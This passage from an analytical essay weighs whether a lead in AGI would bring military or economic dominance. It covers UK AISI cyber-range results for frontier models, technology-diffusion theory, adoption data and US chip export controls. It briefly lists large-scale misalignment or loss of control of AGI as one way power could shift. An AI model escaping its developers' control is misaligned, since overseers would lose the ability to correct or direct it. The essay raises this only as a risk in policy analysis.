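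By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to UK AISI. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and only weeks earlier Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported that no model could finish it. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the latest models were ahead of even the faster trend.

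The company network has only about 20 machines. The table compares that test with a cyberattack on a major power's nuclear forces.

| | Simulated company network | Nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attacker starts inside | Attacker must get into isolated systems |
| Defenders | None active | Military staff on alert |
| Targets | One small network | Many separate systems |
| Success needed | 6 in 10 was a record in May | Almost certain, at the first attempt |
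| Afterwards | Test ends | Systems must stay disabled until other forces destroy the weapons |

A model with a 60 percent chance of taking over each of ten independent networks would have only a 0.6 percent chance of taking over all ten. That chance could be higher if the networks shared a flaw, but real defences would lower it. Models have improved since May, and a test without defenders doesn't measure how they would perform against a military network.

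Real attacks so far give some reason for caution about how much cyberweapons can achieve. Russia has had strong reasons to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, but Weisiger observes that it has not managed to disable the country. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a similar argument from sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking benchmarks but its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe after a product launch is weak evidence, however, because a government preparing a surprise attack would also stay quiet.

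AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers. Burdette's team suggests that AI could write software with far fewer flaws for attackers to exploit, although the AI systems that guard a network could also become targets. The danger is greatest during the transition, when a leading state has secured its own systems and a rival still depends on old software. Chinese models are only months behind in hacking, so that period could be short.

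Most documented uses of AI on the battlefield are much simpler than AGI. When Paul Scharre visited Ukraine in 2024, most drones still had human pilots and depended on a radio link, he writes in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*. Ukraine now also uses small AI models on a large scale. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes these as roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models and able to run on modest hardware. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training AI to recognise radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. None of this requires a frontier model, so a lead in frontier AI does not yet bring a comparable lead in battlefield AI.

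China's armed forces want to use AI to speed up the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to destroying it. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from Chinese military publications. The articles describe scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI. They may not reflect what Chinese units do in practice, but they don't suggest that China is close to military supremacy.

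### How likely is supremacy?

Nobody has shown that AI can find a submarine fleet or shut down a major power's nuclear command, and the public tests of AI hacking are far easier than either task. This evidence is a better guide to 2026 than to a world with superintelligence. If a state has AGI and keeps its lead, its chance of gaining a reliable way to disarm Russia, China or the United States is perhaps one in five if AI research accelerates until AI is far beyond the best humans, and close to zero otherwise. An earlier section put the chance of such an acceleration at about half that of a more modest speed-up, so the overall figure is about one in ten. The chance is higher against North Korea or another state with few launchers.

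If the fourth step of the near-term argument required this kind of supremacy, its probability would fall from 70 to about 10 percent, and the probability of the whole argument would fall from about 11 to about 1.5 percent. Seventy percent still seems reasonable for the weaker claim that a lead in AI brings greater military force. A state could use that force against countries without nuclear weapons, or in disputes that a nuclear-armed rival does not consider worth a nuclear war.

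## Does power go to the country that invents or the one that adopts?

In 1913 German companies made almost nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes, which were among the most advanced products of the time. The United States imported most of its dyes, yet it had the world's largest economy and was pulling further ahead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a technological revolution favours the country that spreads new technology most widely through its economy, whether or not that country invented it. If he is right, the first state to build AGI could lose ground to one that got it later and used it more widely.

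### Ding's theory

Ding focuses mainly on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use and which keep improving for decades. They raise productivity slowly because each industry has to find its own way to use them. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one big motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

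Changes like this take many fairly ordinary engineers. Ding thinks their supply depends on a country's schools, universities and professional bodies, which he calls its skill infrastructure. A country that trains more people to use a new technology can adapt it to more industries, so productivity rises across the economy for decades. The country can then afford more military power.

The older theory is that a country rises by dominating a new industry while that industry is young and very profitable. But new industries are small. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows by 20 percent a year adds 0.4 percentage points to national growth. A technology that raises productivity by 1 percent a year in 80 percent of the economy adds 0.8 points.

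### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on three periods. In the first, from about 1780 to 1840, Britain became the leading power although France had better scientific schools. Britain had more mechanics and instrument makers who could build, repair and adapt iron machines for many kinds of workshops. Steam engines spread too slowly to explain much of Britain's early lead.

Between 1870 and 1914, the United States overtook Britain, while Germany led in chemistry. American companies used machine tools to make interchangeable parts for guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies set common standards for parts such as screws, so methods that worked in one industry could easily spread to others.

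The third period runs from 1960 to 2000. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and, by the late 1980s, made most of the world's memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. But American companies used computers in more industries, from banking to retail, and American universities had developed computer science much earlier. American productivity growth rose in the mid-1990s, and Japan never caught up.

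The second case is the best evidence for Ding because the country that gained most was behind in the most science-based industry. The other two separate adoption from invention less clearly, since Britons invented many of the machines that made Britain rich, and Americans invented the microprocessor. Each case also has competing explanations. For example, the United States had far more land and people than Britain, and Japan's property and stock markets collapsed around 1990. The three cases show that leading an advanced industry isn't enough to make a country the leading power, but they are too few to establish a general law.

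Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) similarly argue in *AI and International Security* that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic shifts have often mattered more in military history than particular weapons. For instance, the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude, also brought distant countries within reach of European navies. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told them that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it.

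One of their own examples makes invention look more important. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Sensor research would then be fifty years beyond the level expected when the newest American missile submarines retire, and the last of those submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. Even a navy that was excellent at adopting technology might be unable to replace its fleet in time.

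### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool whose effects people and institutions will shape, not a separate species. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. Kapoor's *In 2025, AI Adoption Will Continue to Lag Innovation* uses Ding's phrase "innovation fallacy" for the mistake of expecting economic effects before an invention has spread.

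They separate invention, application and adoption. Jotwell, where law professors review scholarship, illustrates this with legal work. A company invents a better language model, someone builds a legal research tool with it, and then law firms have to start using the tool. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, splits adoption into two steps, in which a firm first chooses to use a product and then changes its procedures, staffing and rules to suit it.

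Each stage is limited in how fast it can move. Invention depends partly on feedback from real use, since AI has already learned much of what it can from the internet. Narayanan's talk slides, available on the World Bank's website, give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades because they had to learn on real roads.

Applications are limited by reliability. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI system does it in one minute but gets it wrong 5 percent of the time, and a person needs 20 minutes to check each answer. If the person redoes the wrong ones, the average time per task is:

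1 + 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 24 minutes

So the AI is 60 times as fast as the person, but the work gets done only 2.5 times as fast. Where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine, checking the AI's work may take longer than the original task.

Adoption depends on how quickly people learn new habits, and on organisations, laws and business models, which change even more slowly. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview in Persuasion, Narayanan predicts that the whole process will take decades. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls that in 2017 a man who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months.

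### The latest version and its critics

Narayanan and Kapoor have become slightly more cautious about AI that improves itself. In September 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) that their thesis would hold even if AI capabilities became self-improving, because benefits and risks come from using AI rather than from developing it. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work. This change is sensible, but it means that we can't use the framework to predict whether the discontinuity will happen, and the case for near-term dominance depends on whether it does.

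Some of the replies are mostly about the word "normal". Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the label, and an Effective Altruism Forum post, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that the systems the essay allows for would be very close to AGI. A LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical work but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor understate how much AI could change human life. Even if all of these points are right, adoption could still take decades.

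The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) raises a more serious objection in *AI is not a normal technology*. theahura thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything people can, including managing other AIs. Companies can pay people to record themselves doing any job, then train the next model on the recordings. This is a good argument that AI will keep gaining skills, but not that it will spread quickly. Someone has to agree to the recording, pay for it and trust the result, all of which are part of adoption.

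### How far has adoption gone?

The share of American firms that tell the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. If that pace held, half of all firms would report using AI in early 2031. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also published in August, found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

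Using AI now and then is much more common than relying on it. According to Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, a global workforce survey by PwC found that 14 percent of employees used generative AI daily and 6 percent used agents. Narayanan's slides cite an older estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI makes people about 25 percent more productive while they are using it:

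3.5 percent of hours × 25 percent = 0.875 percent

Software is the hardest case to explain for people who expect fast results from AI, because AI is very good at coding and new programs need no new factories. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Some of the extra code may have gone into improving existing programs, which a count of releases would miss. Still, most of the gain in coding seems to be lost before it produces software people want.

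In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk from November, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel says people are adopting generative AI in a way that is normal to the point of being boring.

China's record is harder to judge. China's official internet survey counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, about 36 percent of the population, which is close to the older American figure for adults. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a 2026 opinion piece, argues that China is probably ahead in deployment. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, and people around the world have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. The article also claims that the American lead in frontier models has shrunk to two or three months, which is shorter than nearly every published measurement.

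Ding reached the opposite conclusion about China before most of this growth. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume, and he told The Wire China that the United States is better at it. Evidence that ordinary Chinese companies have used AI to raise their output faster than American ones would count against him, but chatbot user counts and model downloads don't measure that. A person can use Doubao every day for recipes, and a Qwen download by a start-up in California helps the American economy more than the Chinese one. But Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* suggests that Chinese developers are pursuing kinds of progress besides frontier ability, partly because Beijing wants them to.

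### Turning AGI into power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks and do each one more cheaply than the alternatives, which would sometimes be unworkable.

Even a very capable system can cost too much to be worth adopting. Suppose an AGI can write an intelligence report for $50, while a human analyst costs $400. If a mistake could start an international crisis, the government may want an analyst to spend as long checking the report as writing one would take, so the AGI would save no money. The same system might save a lot of money on translating documents, where mistakes matter less.

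Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- downstream political effects

Most arguments for dominance consider only growth and weapons. Even without faster growth or better weapons, a country could gain influence through information, for example if people in a hundred countries got their news and advice from its AI. Losing control of AGI, or the political effects of having it, could easily weaken the state that got it first. If AGI put a fifth of that state's workers out of a job within three years, its government might spend those years dealing with riots and elections rather than using its advantage abroad.

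Stokes describes his analysis as informed speculation, and he doesn't estimate how large the effects of his mechanisms would be. The mechanisms are most useful for checking claims that skip from a capability to its political result. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* makes the same point about war, arguing that AGI could bring strategic surprise only if armed forces built its applications into their military capabilities.

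### Could AGI do the adopting itself?

The best reason to doubt that Ding's cases apply to AGI is that AGI could train mechanics and redesign factories, which steam engines and electric motors couldn't do. In the terms of Sytsma's RAND study, AGI would supply agents, whereas all three of Ding's revolutions spread tools.

The objection is strongest against what Ding's theory says about skills. If a company can rent the AGI equivalent of a thousand competent engineers by the hour, the number of engineers its country has trained matters much less. An AGI could read a company's files, interview its staff, write the new software and then do the work. Companies that refused to change might lose their customers to new ones that used AGI from the start.

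But a shortage of skills is only one reason adoption is slow. Suppose a technology takes 20 years to spread, with eight years for learning how to use it, seven for replacing buildings and equipment, and five for changing laws, contracts and habits. If AGI makes the learning 20 times faster but doesn't speed up the other two parts, the total is still 12.4 years. If it also halves the time they take, the total is 6.4 years.

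The length of this process determines how much a head start is worth. Suppose the share of the economy that uses AGI follows an S-shaped curve, and T is the number of years it takes to go from 10 to 90 percent. If a rival follows the same curve after a delay, the largest gap between the two shares is:

largest gap = tanh(1.1 × lead / T)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which barely changes small numbers and never goes above 1. For a lead of six months, the formula gives:

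| Years to go from 10 to 90 percent | Largest gap in adoption |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 percentage points |
| 10 | 5 points |
| 5 | 11 points |
| 1 | 50 points |

If adoption takes a decade, a rival can easily make up for a late start by adopting AGI faster. Suppose the leader takes ten years to expand AGI from 10 to 90 percent of its economy, and the rival takes five. Each starts with AGI in 1 percent of its economy, but the rival starts six months later. The rival overtakes the leader one year after the leader starts. By year six, AGI is in 56 percent of the rival's economy and 12 percent of the leader's. If AGI could spread through an economy in one year, however, a six-month lead would be enormous.

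Current AI does not adopt itself nearly that well. In an August 2026 essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In the two case studies behind it, by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Pruet and colleagues estimate that American AI chips could already produce, in a single day, several times the text of all the books ever written. They think that either AI isn't yet capable enough to turn that output into national power, or people haven't found the right methods, like the factory owners who used electricity to turn their old shafts. AGI would supply the capability if that is what's missing. It could also help look for better methods, but companies would still have to try them out.

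A whole economy would probably take at least five years to absorb AGI, because machines, buildings and laws change slowly even with excellent advice. A few organisations, such as a cyber command or a chip designer, could move much faster. Armed forces as a whole would find this harder, since they have to buy equipment and train units, and Danzig's remark suggests they are not quick to absorb software either.

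The fourth step of the near-term argument is that a lead converts into wealth and military force. If the conversion can take decades, this step still has about a 70 percent chance, because the leading state would surely get a lot of use out of AGI eventually. But its rival would too, so the leader has to convert its lead before the rival catches up. That has perhaps a 35 percent chance, mostly because fast adoption in a few military and research organisations might be enough. With the other steps unchanged, the chance that the whole argument holds falls from about 11 percent to about 5 percent.

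### What to watch

Software should provide the earliest evidence of whether AI can manage its own adoption. If it can, software releases and downloads should start to catch up with coding activity as agents take over testing, design and customer support. McKinsey's 37 percent should also start to rise with each generation of models. A stronger sign would be new companies with very few employees taking a large share of an old industry, such as insurance or accounting, within two or three years.

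The opposite pattern would support Ding's view. Productivity would increasingly differ between countries with access to equally good models, and the countries with more people trained to use AI would do better. The clearest evidence would be if a country's models stayed six months behind the leader's for years while its companies got more out of AI than the leader's companies did.

Some of the most popular evidence can't settle the question. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising and hundreds of millions more people to use chatbots. Rapid early growth in AI companies' revenue is also ambiguous, because customers often pay for a new technology for years before they learn to use it well.

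## Which countries and policies do short and long timelines favour?

A government that expects AGI in three years should spend its money differently from one that expects it in fifteen. A nuclear power station ordered today could supply data centres in fifteen years, but it would almost certainly not be running in three. The best policy also depends on how far AI progress goes and how easily rivals can copy it, and governments often don't state their assumptions about either.

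Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman tried to make these assumptions explicit in a January 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reprints the essay.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or plans to imitate later. Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations.

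| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a crash programme, with the tightest possible controls |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, go carefully, share with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep racing, but put much more into defences |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
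| 5 | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and push early adoption |
| 6 | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and widely shared benefits |
| 7 | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Spread American AI abroad as fast as possible |
| 8 | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G networks |

In World One, the two countries race for a superintelligence that a follower can't quickly reproduce. Washington might then need a second Manhattan Project, with military secrecy and perhaps wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. It would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might be faster. If it built a superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to stop everyone else from building one.

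If copying is easy, as in World Three, a single national project loses most of its security value because rivals soon have whatever it builds. Private investors may also hold back, since imitators would take their profits. Sullivan and Feldman would still favour racing, because even a short period in which only China had superintelligence would be dangerous, but they would put far more effort into protecting computer networks, infrastructure and public health from attackers with equally good AI.

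In World Seven, copying is easy and China is racing, but there is no superintelligence. The United States and China then compete mainly for users. The United States would help pay for data centres and networks abroad, and might give away safe versions of its models so that other countries build on them instead of on Chinese ones. Secrecy would achieve little, and export controls could backfire by slowing American sales while China copied what it needed.

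The answer about China's intentions seems the least stable of the three. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would start racing overnight. A policy that relies on China staying out of the race could therefore fail just when it matters most.

The framework also has no place for dates. Superintelligence in 2030 and superintelligence in 2045 can both fall in World One, although a chip factory begun now would be useful only in the second case. We can add dates with the estimates from earlier sections. These were 45 percent for AGI by the end of 2031, one in three for an acceleration that then takes AI far beyond the best humans, and 40 percent for a lead of at least a year:

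0.45 × 0.33 × 0.40 = 6 percent

So there is about a 6 percent chance of being in World One or World Two on a short timeline. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to prepare for World One even if they think it unlikely, because the stakes are highest there. That is a good reason to draft plans for a crash programme, which costs little, but a weaker reason to start one, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and might convince China that it has to race.

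### Does early AGI favour the United States?

Many analysts think early AGI favours the United States, which has more chips and capital, and that late AGI favours China, which has more electricity and factories and would have time to develop its own chips.

| Asset | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in AI chip clusters, May 2025 | About 75% of world total | About 15% |
| AI chip output in 2026, in units of Nvidia's B300 | 6.89 million | 62,000–160,000 (Huawei) |
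| Spending by large technology companies | $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | $7.6 billion by Alibaba in one quarter |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 terawatt-hours | About 10,000 terawatt-hours |
| Share of world manufacturing, 2023 | About 17% | About 28% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |

The cluster figures come from Segal and the American spending figure from Brookings. The chip estimates come from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and are quoted by David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who advocates tight export controls. The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics.

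The computing gap is fivefold by Segal's figures and 16-fold by the 80,000 Hours estimate mentioned earlier. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. All three estimates give the United States a big advantage for the next few years.

America's lead over China is much larger in new chips than in existing ones. Huawei makes China's most powerful AI chips, and this year it will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much computing capacity as American companies. If its output started at 2 percent of America's and grew 30 percent a year relative to it, Huawei would reach 4 percent after three years and draw level after fifteen.

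China's electricity can't make up for its shortage of chips yet. A B300 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 160,000 of them would need roughly a quarter of a gigawatt. Even if Huawei's chips used three times as much power for the same work, a year's output would need less than one gigawatt, including cooling. That is about what the largest American data centre uses. Cheap power lets China tolerate inefficient chips, but a bigger power surplus won't help until it can make or buy many more chips.

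How far China lags in chips depends on what we measure. According to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, China is at least ten years behind in making the best chips. Feith notes that Huawei's latest chip still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022, which suggests a gap of four years or more in finished products. Either gap could close within fifteen years but not within three, though Nvidia will keep improving too.

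The claim that long timelines favour China is weaker than the claim that short ones favour the United States. Fifteen years would give China time to build chip factories, but the United States could use the same time to build power stations. It can also draw on factories in Japan, South Korea and Europe if its alliances hold. And as Ding's work on diffusion suggests, Japan did not overtake the United States by leading in manufacturing. A long timeline removes much of the American advantage without clearly giving China one. If AGI arrives by 2031, there is perhaps an 85 percent chance that an American company builds it first. If it arrives around 2041, 60 percent seems more reasonable.

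If AGI were easy to copy, its early arrival would favour the United States only in some kinds of work, and China in others. Suppose a Chinese company stole the weights of an American AGI within a week. The United States would still have more chips, so it could run perhaps five or six times as many copies, which would matter a great deal for research and office work. But China installs almost nine times as many industrial robots and has far more factories, so it might get more out of each copy in physical production.

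China is already using open models to make up for its lack of chips. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how Chinese laboratories publish their models, outside developers adapt them, and the improvements attract more users. This cycle helps keep China near the frontier. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Export controls as they now stand

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction twice in a year. The Biden administration first restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the officials behind the controls included a former existential-risk researcher, and that the administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release.

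President Trump loosened the controls in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, and let Nvidia apply to sell China its H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the January rule. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory had to test the chips, and a 25 percent tariff applied to chips that passed through the United States.

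Chip approvals, sales and deliveries are easy to confuse. Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested. In July, a senior official told Congress that actual H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

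About 600,000 H200s were also waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. If they accounted for all of that $2.4 billion, they would have cost $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. So unless the count is wrong, that quarter's sales can't include most of them.

Washington tightened its chip export controls again on 16 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied computing power to Chinese firms. The earlier controls covered shipments of chips, so Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia's best ones in places such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know it will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access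 to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s.

The next day, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why. The US government has not withdrawn permission for these sales, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on older chips were needed. China has threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

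### What are the controls worth at three years and at fifteen?

Controls delay China by reducing the computing power it can use. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* cites an estimate that rented chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the rate used earlier, losing a third would set China back by:

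log(1.5) / log(14) = 0.15 years

The delay would be just under two months, but it could be longer because Chinese laboratories rely on Nvidia chips especially for training their flagship models. If the rule cut their training compute by two-thirds, the delay would be five months. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect when the company could train its next models.

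A delay of two to five months would be valuable to the United States if AGI were three years away. With capability doubling every four months, a six-month lead is a 2.8-fold advantage, and the delay would increase it to between 4-fold and 7-fold. Anthropic makes the short-timeline case in a paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, tighter controls and measures against distillation give democracies a commanding lead, and in the other, looser rules let China stay close. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would benefit from the controls it recommends.

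Over fifteen years, the effect of the controls depends mainly on how much they encourage Chinese chipmaking. In a toy model, China without controls would import chips worth 15 percent of American output every year. It would also make chips worth 2 percent of American output, a share that grows by 20 percent a year. Controls stop the imports, but Chinese companies must then buy from Chinese chipmakers, whose share may grow faster.

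| Scenario | China's yearly chip supply after 3 years, as a share of American output | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 18% | 46% |
| Controls, domestic share still grows 20% a year | 3% | 31% |
| Controls, domestic share grows 25% a year | 4% | 57% |
| Controls, domestic share grows 35% a year | 5% | 180% |

After three years, controls cut China's chip supply by about three-quarters in every case. After fifteen, they leave China with more chips than it would have had without them, even if they speed up domestic growth only from 20 to 25 percent. The controls stop helping the United States after about 13 years in that case, and after about eight in the last row. The starting figures are invented and the model ignores smuggling, but the pattern holds for any increase in domestic growth that lasts long enough.

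American controls probably spur China's chip industry only modestly, since China would be building one anyway. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing restricted imports to make Chinese companies buy domestic chips. Huawei is also limited by manufacturing capacity, and plans to make around 750,000 of its latest chips this year, far fewer than Chinese companies want. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks losing access to American chips could speed up the domestic effort but expects it to "take a while".

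People familiar with DeepSeek say it is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. V5 will be an early test of whether Chinese chips are good enough for frontier training. If it comes close to the American frontier, they are, and the remaining problem is having enough of them.

Controls on chipmaking machines reduce the number of chips China can make for many years, whereas controls on chips reduce its computing power the same year. Machine controls may also encourage Chinese substitutes, but these take much longer to develop than substitute chips. A government that expected AGI in fifteen years could sensibly sell China older chips while withholding the machines, but one that expected it in three would withhold the chips first.

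### What governments say and do

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for dominance and calls for faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI to allies, and stricter enforcement of chip controls. Five months later, the president agreed to allow sales of H200 AI chips to China. That decision makes little sense if he believed AGI was imminent and decisive, but more on a long timeline, because keeping China dependent on American chips might slow its own chip industry. Money and a wish for better relations with Xi could also explain it.

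American officials' use of the word "superintelligence" is poor evidence of what they believe about timelines. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, calls today's AI chips "super intelligence" chips in its announcement of the November rule. The rule, which tightened those controls, followed the Megaspeed scandal rather than a new forecast of AI progress.

China's intentions are less clear. Jacob Stokes of CNAS considers four interpretations of Beijing's interest in AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of all four. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so.

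Other specialists take firmer positions. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. The Wire China reports that most influential policy advisers in China doubt AGI is imminent. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues instead that AGI is a top-priority project. Its evidence includes the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city government and the science ministry.

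Xi's statements fit Chan's reading better. AEI's *China’s AI Strategy* quotes an official report in which he stresses combining AI with industry, upgrading traditional sectors and sharing data. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets, including more than 90 percent use of AI devices and agents by 2030. The Jamestown Foundation cites the same plan as evidence for its view, so official documents alone won't show which reading is right.

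Beijing's behaviour is more informative, because it has left 600,000 of the best chips it could legally import sitting in Hong Kong. A government that expected AGI within three years would be very unlikely to do that. China's leaders therefore seem to expect a long contest, or at least to care more about independence than speed. Chinese companies may be in more of a hurry than their government. In November, DeepSeek restricted its chatbot to free up computing power for training.

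For most of 2026, both governments acted as though AGI was a long way off. The United States has moved towards a short-timeline policy since November, though mostly for other reasons.

### Europe and other middle powers

Europe has the least to gain from early AGI. Negele and colleagues find that it hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, its companies' models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and it pays much more for electricity than the United States. European leaders have noticed that forecasts have shortened. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that she now expected it in 2026.

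The EU's plans are becoming more ambitious, but Negele and colleagues judge them too small and fragmented for a world with AGI. They fear that Europe will have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and growing irrelevance. They recommend a major official study of how to prepare, rather than a list of investments. Such a study would work well if AGI arrived in 2040, but if it took a year, it would use up a third of a three-year timeline.

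Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states each hope to become strong in some part of the AI supply chain, such as chips, energy or data centres, and hope that wide adoption will matter as much as invention. Segal thinks this may be unrealistic if AI rapidly improves itself, because the leaders would then get too far ahead for others to catch up. The strategy is sensible if timelines are long.

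Countries that host data centres have less control than they might appear to. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Even if these countries own the land, power stations and buildings, they still need Washington's approval for the chips.

If AGI is close, a middle power's best option is probably to secure reliable access to someone else's, because building a frontier model from scratch would take too long. It could bargain with things the leader needs, as the Netherlands could with its machines for making advanced chips. If AGI is fifteen years away, training engineers and helping companies adopt AI would probably do more for a middle power than building a national model that is always a year behind.

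### Could companies hold the power instead?

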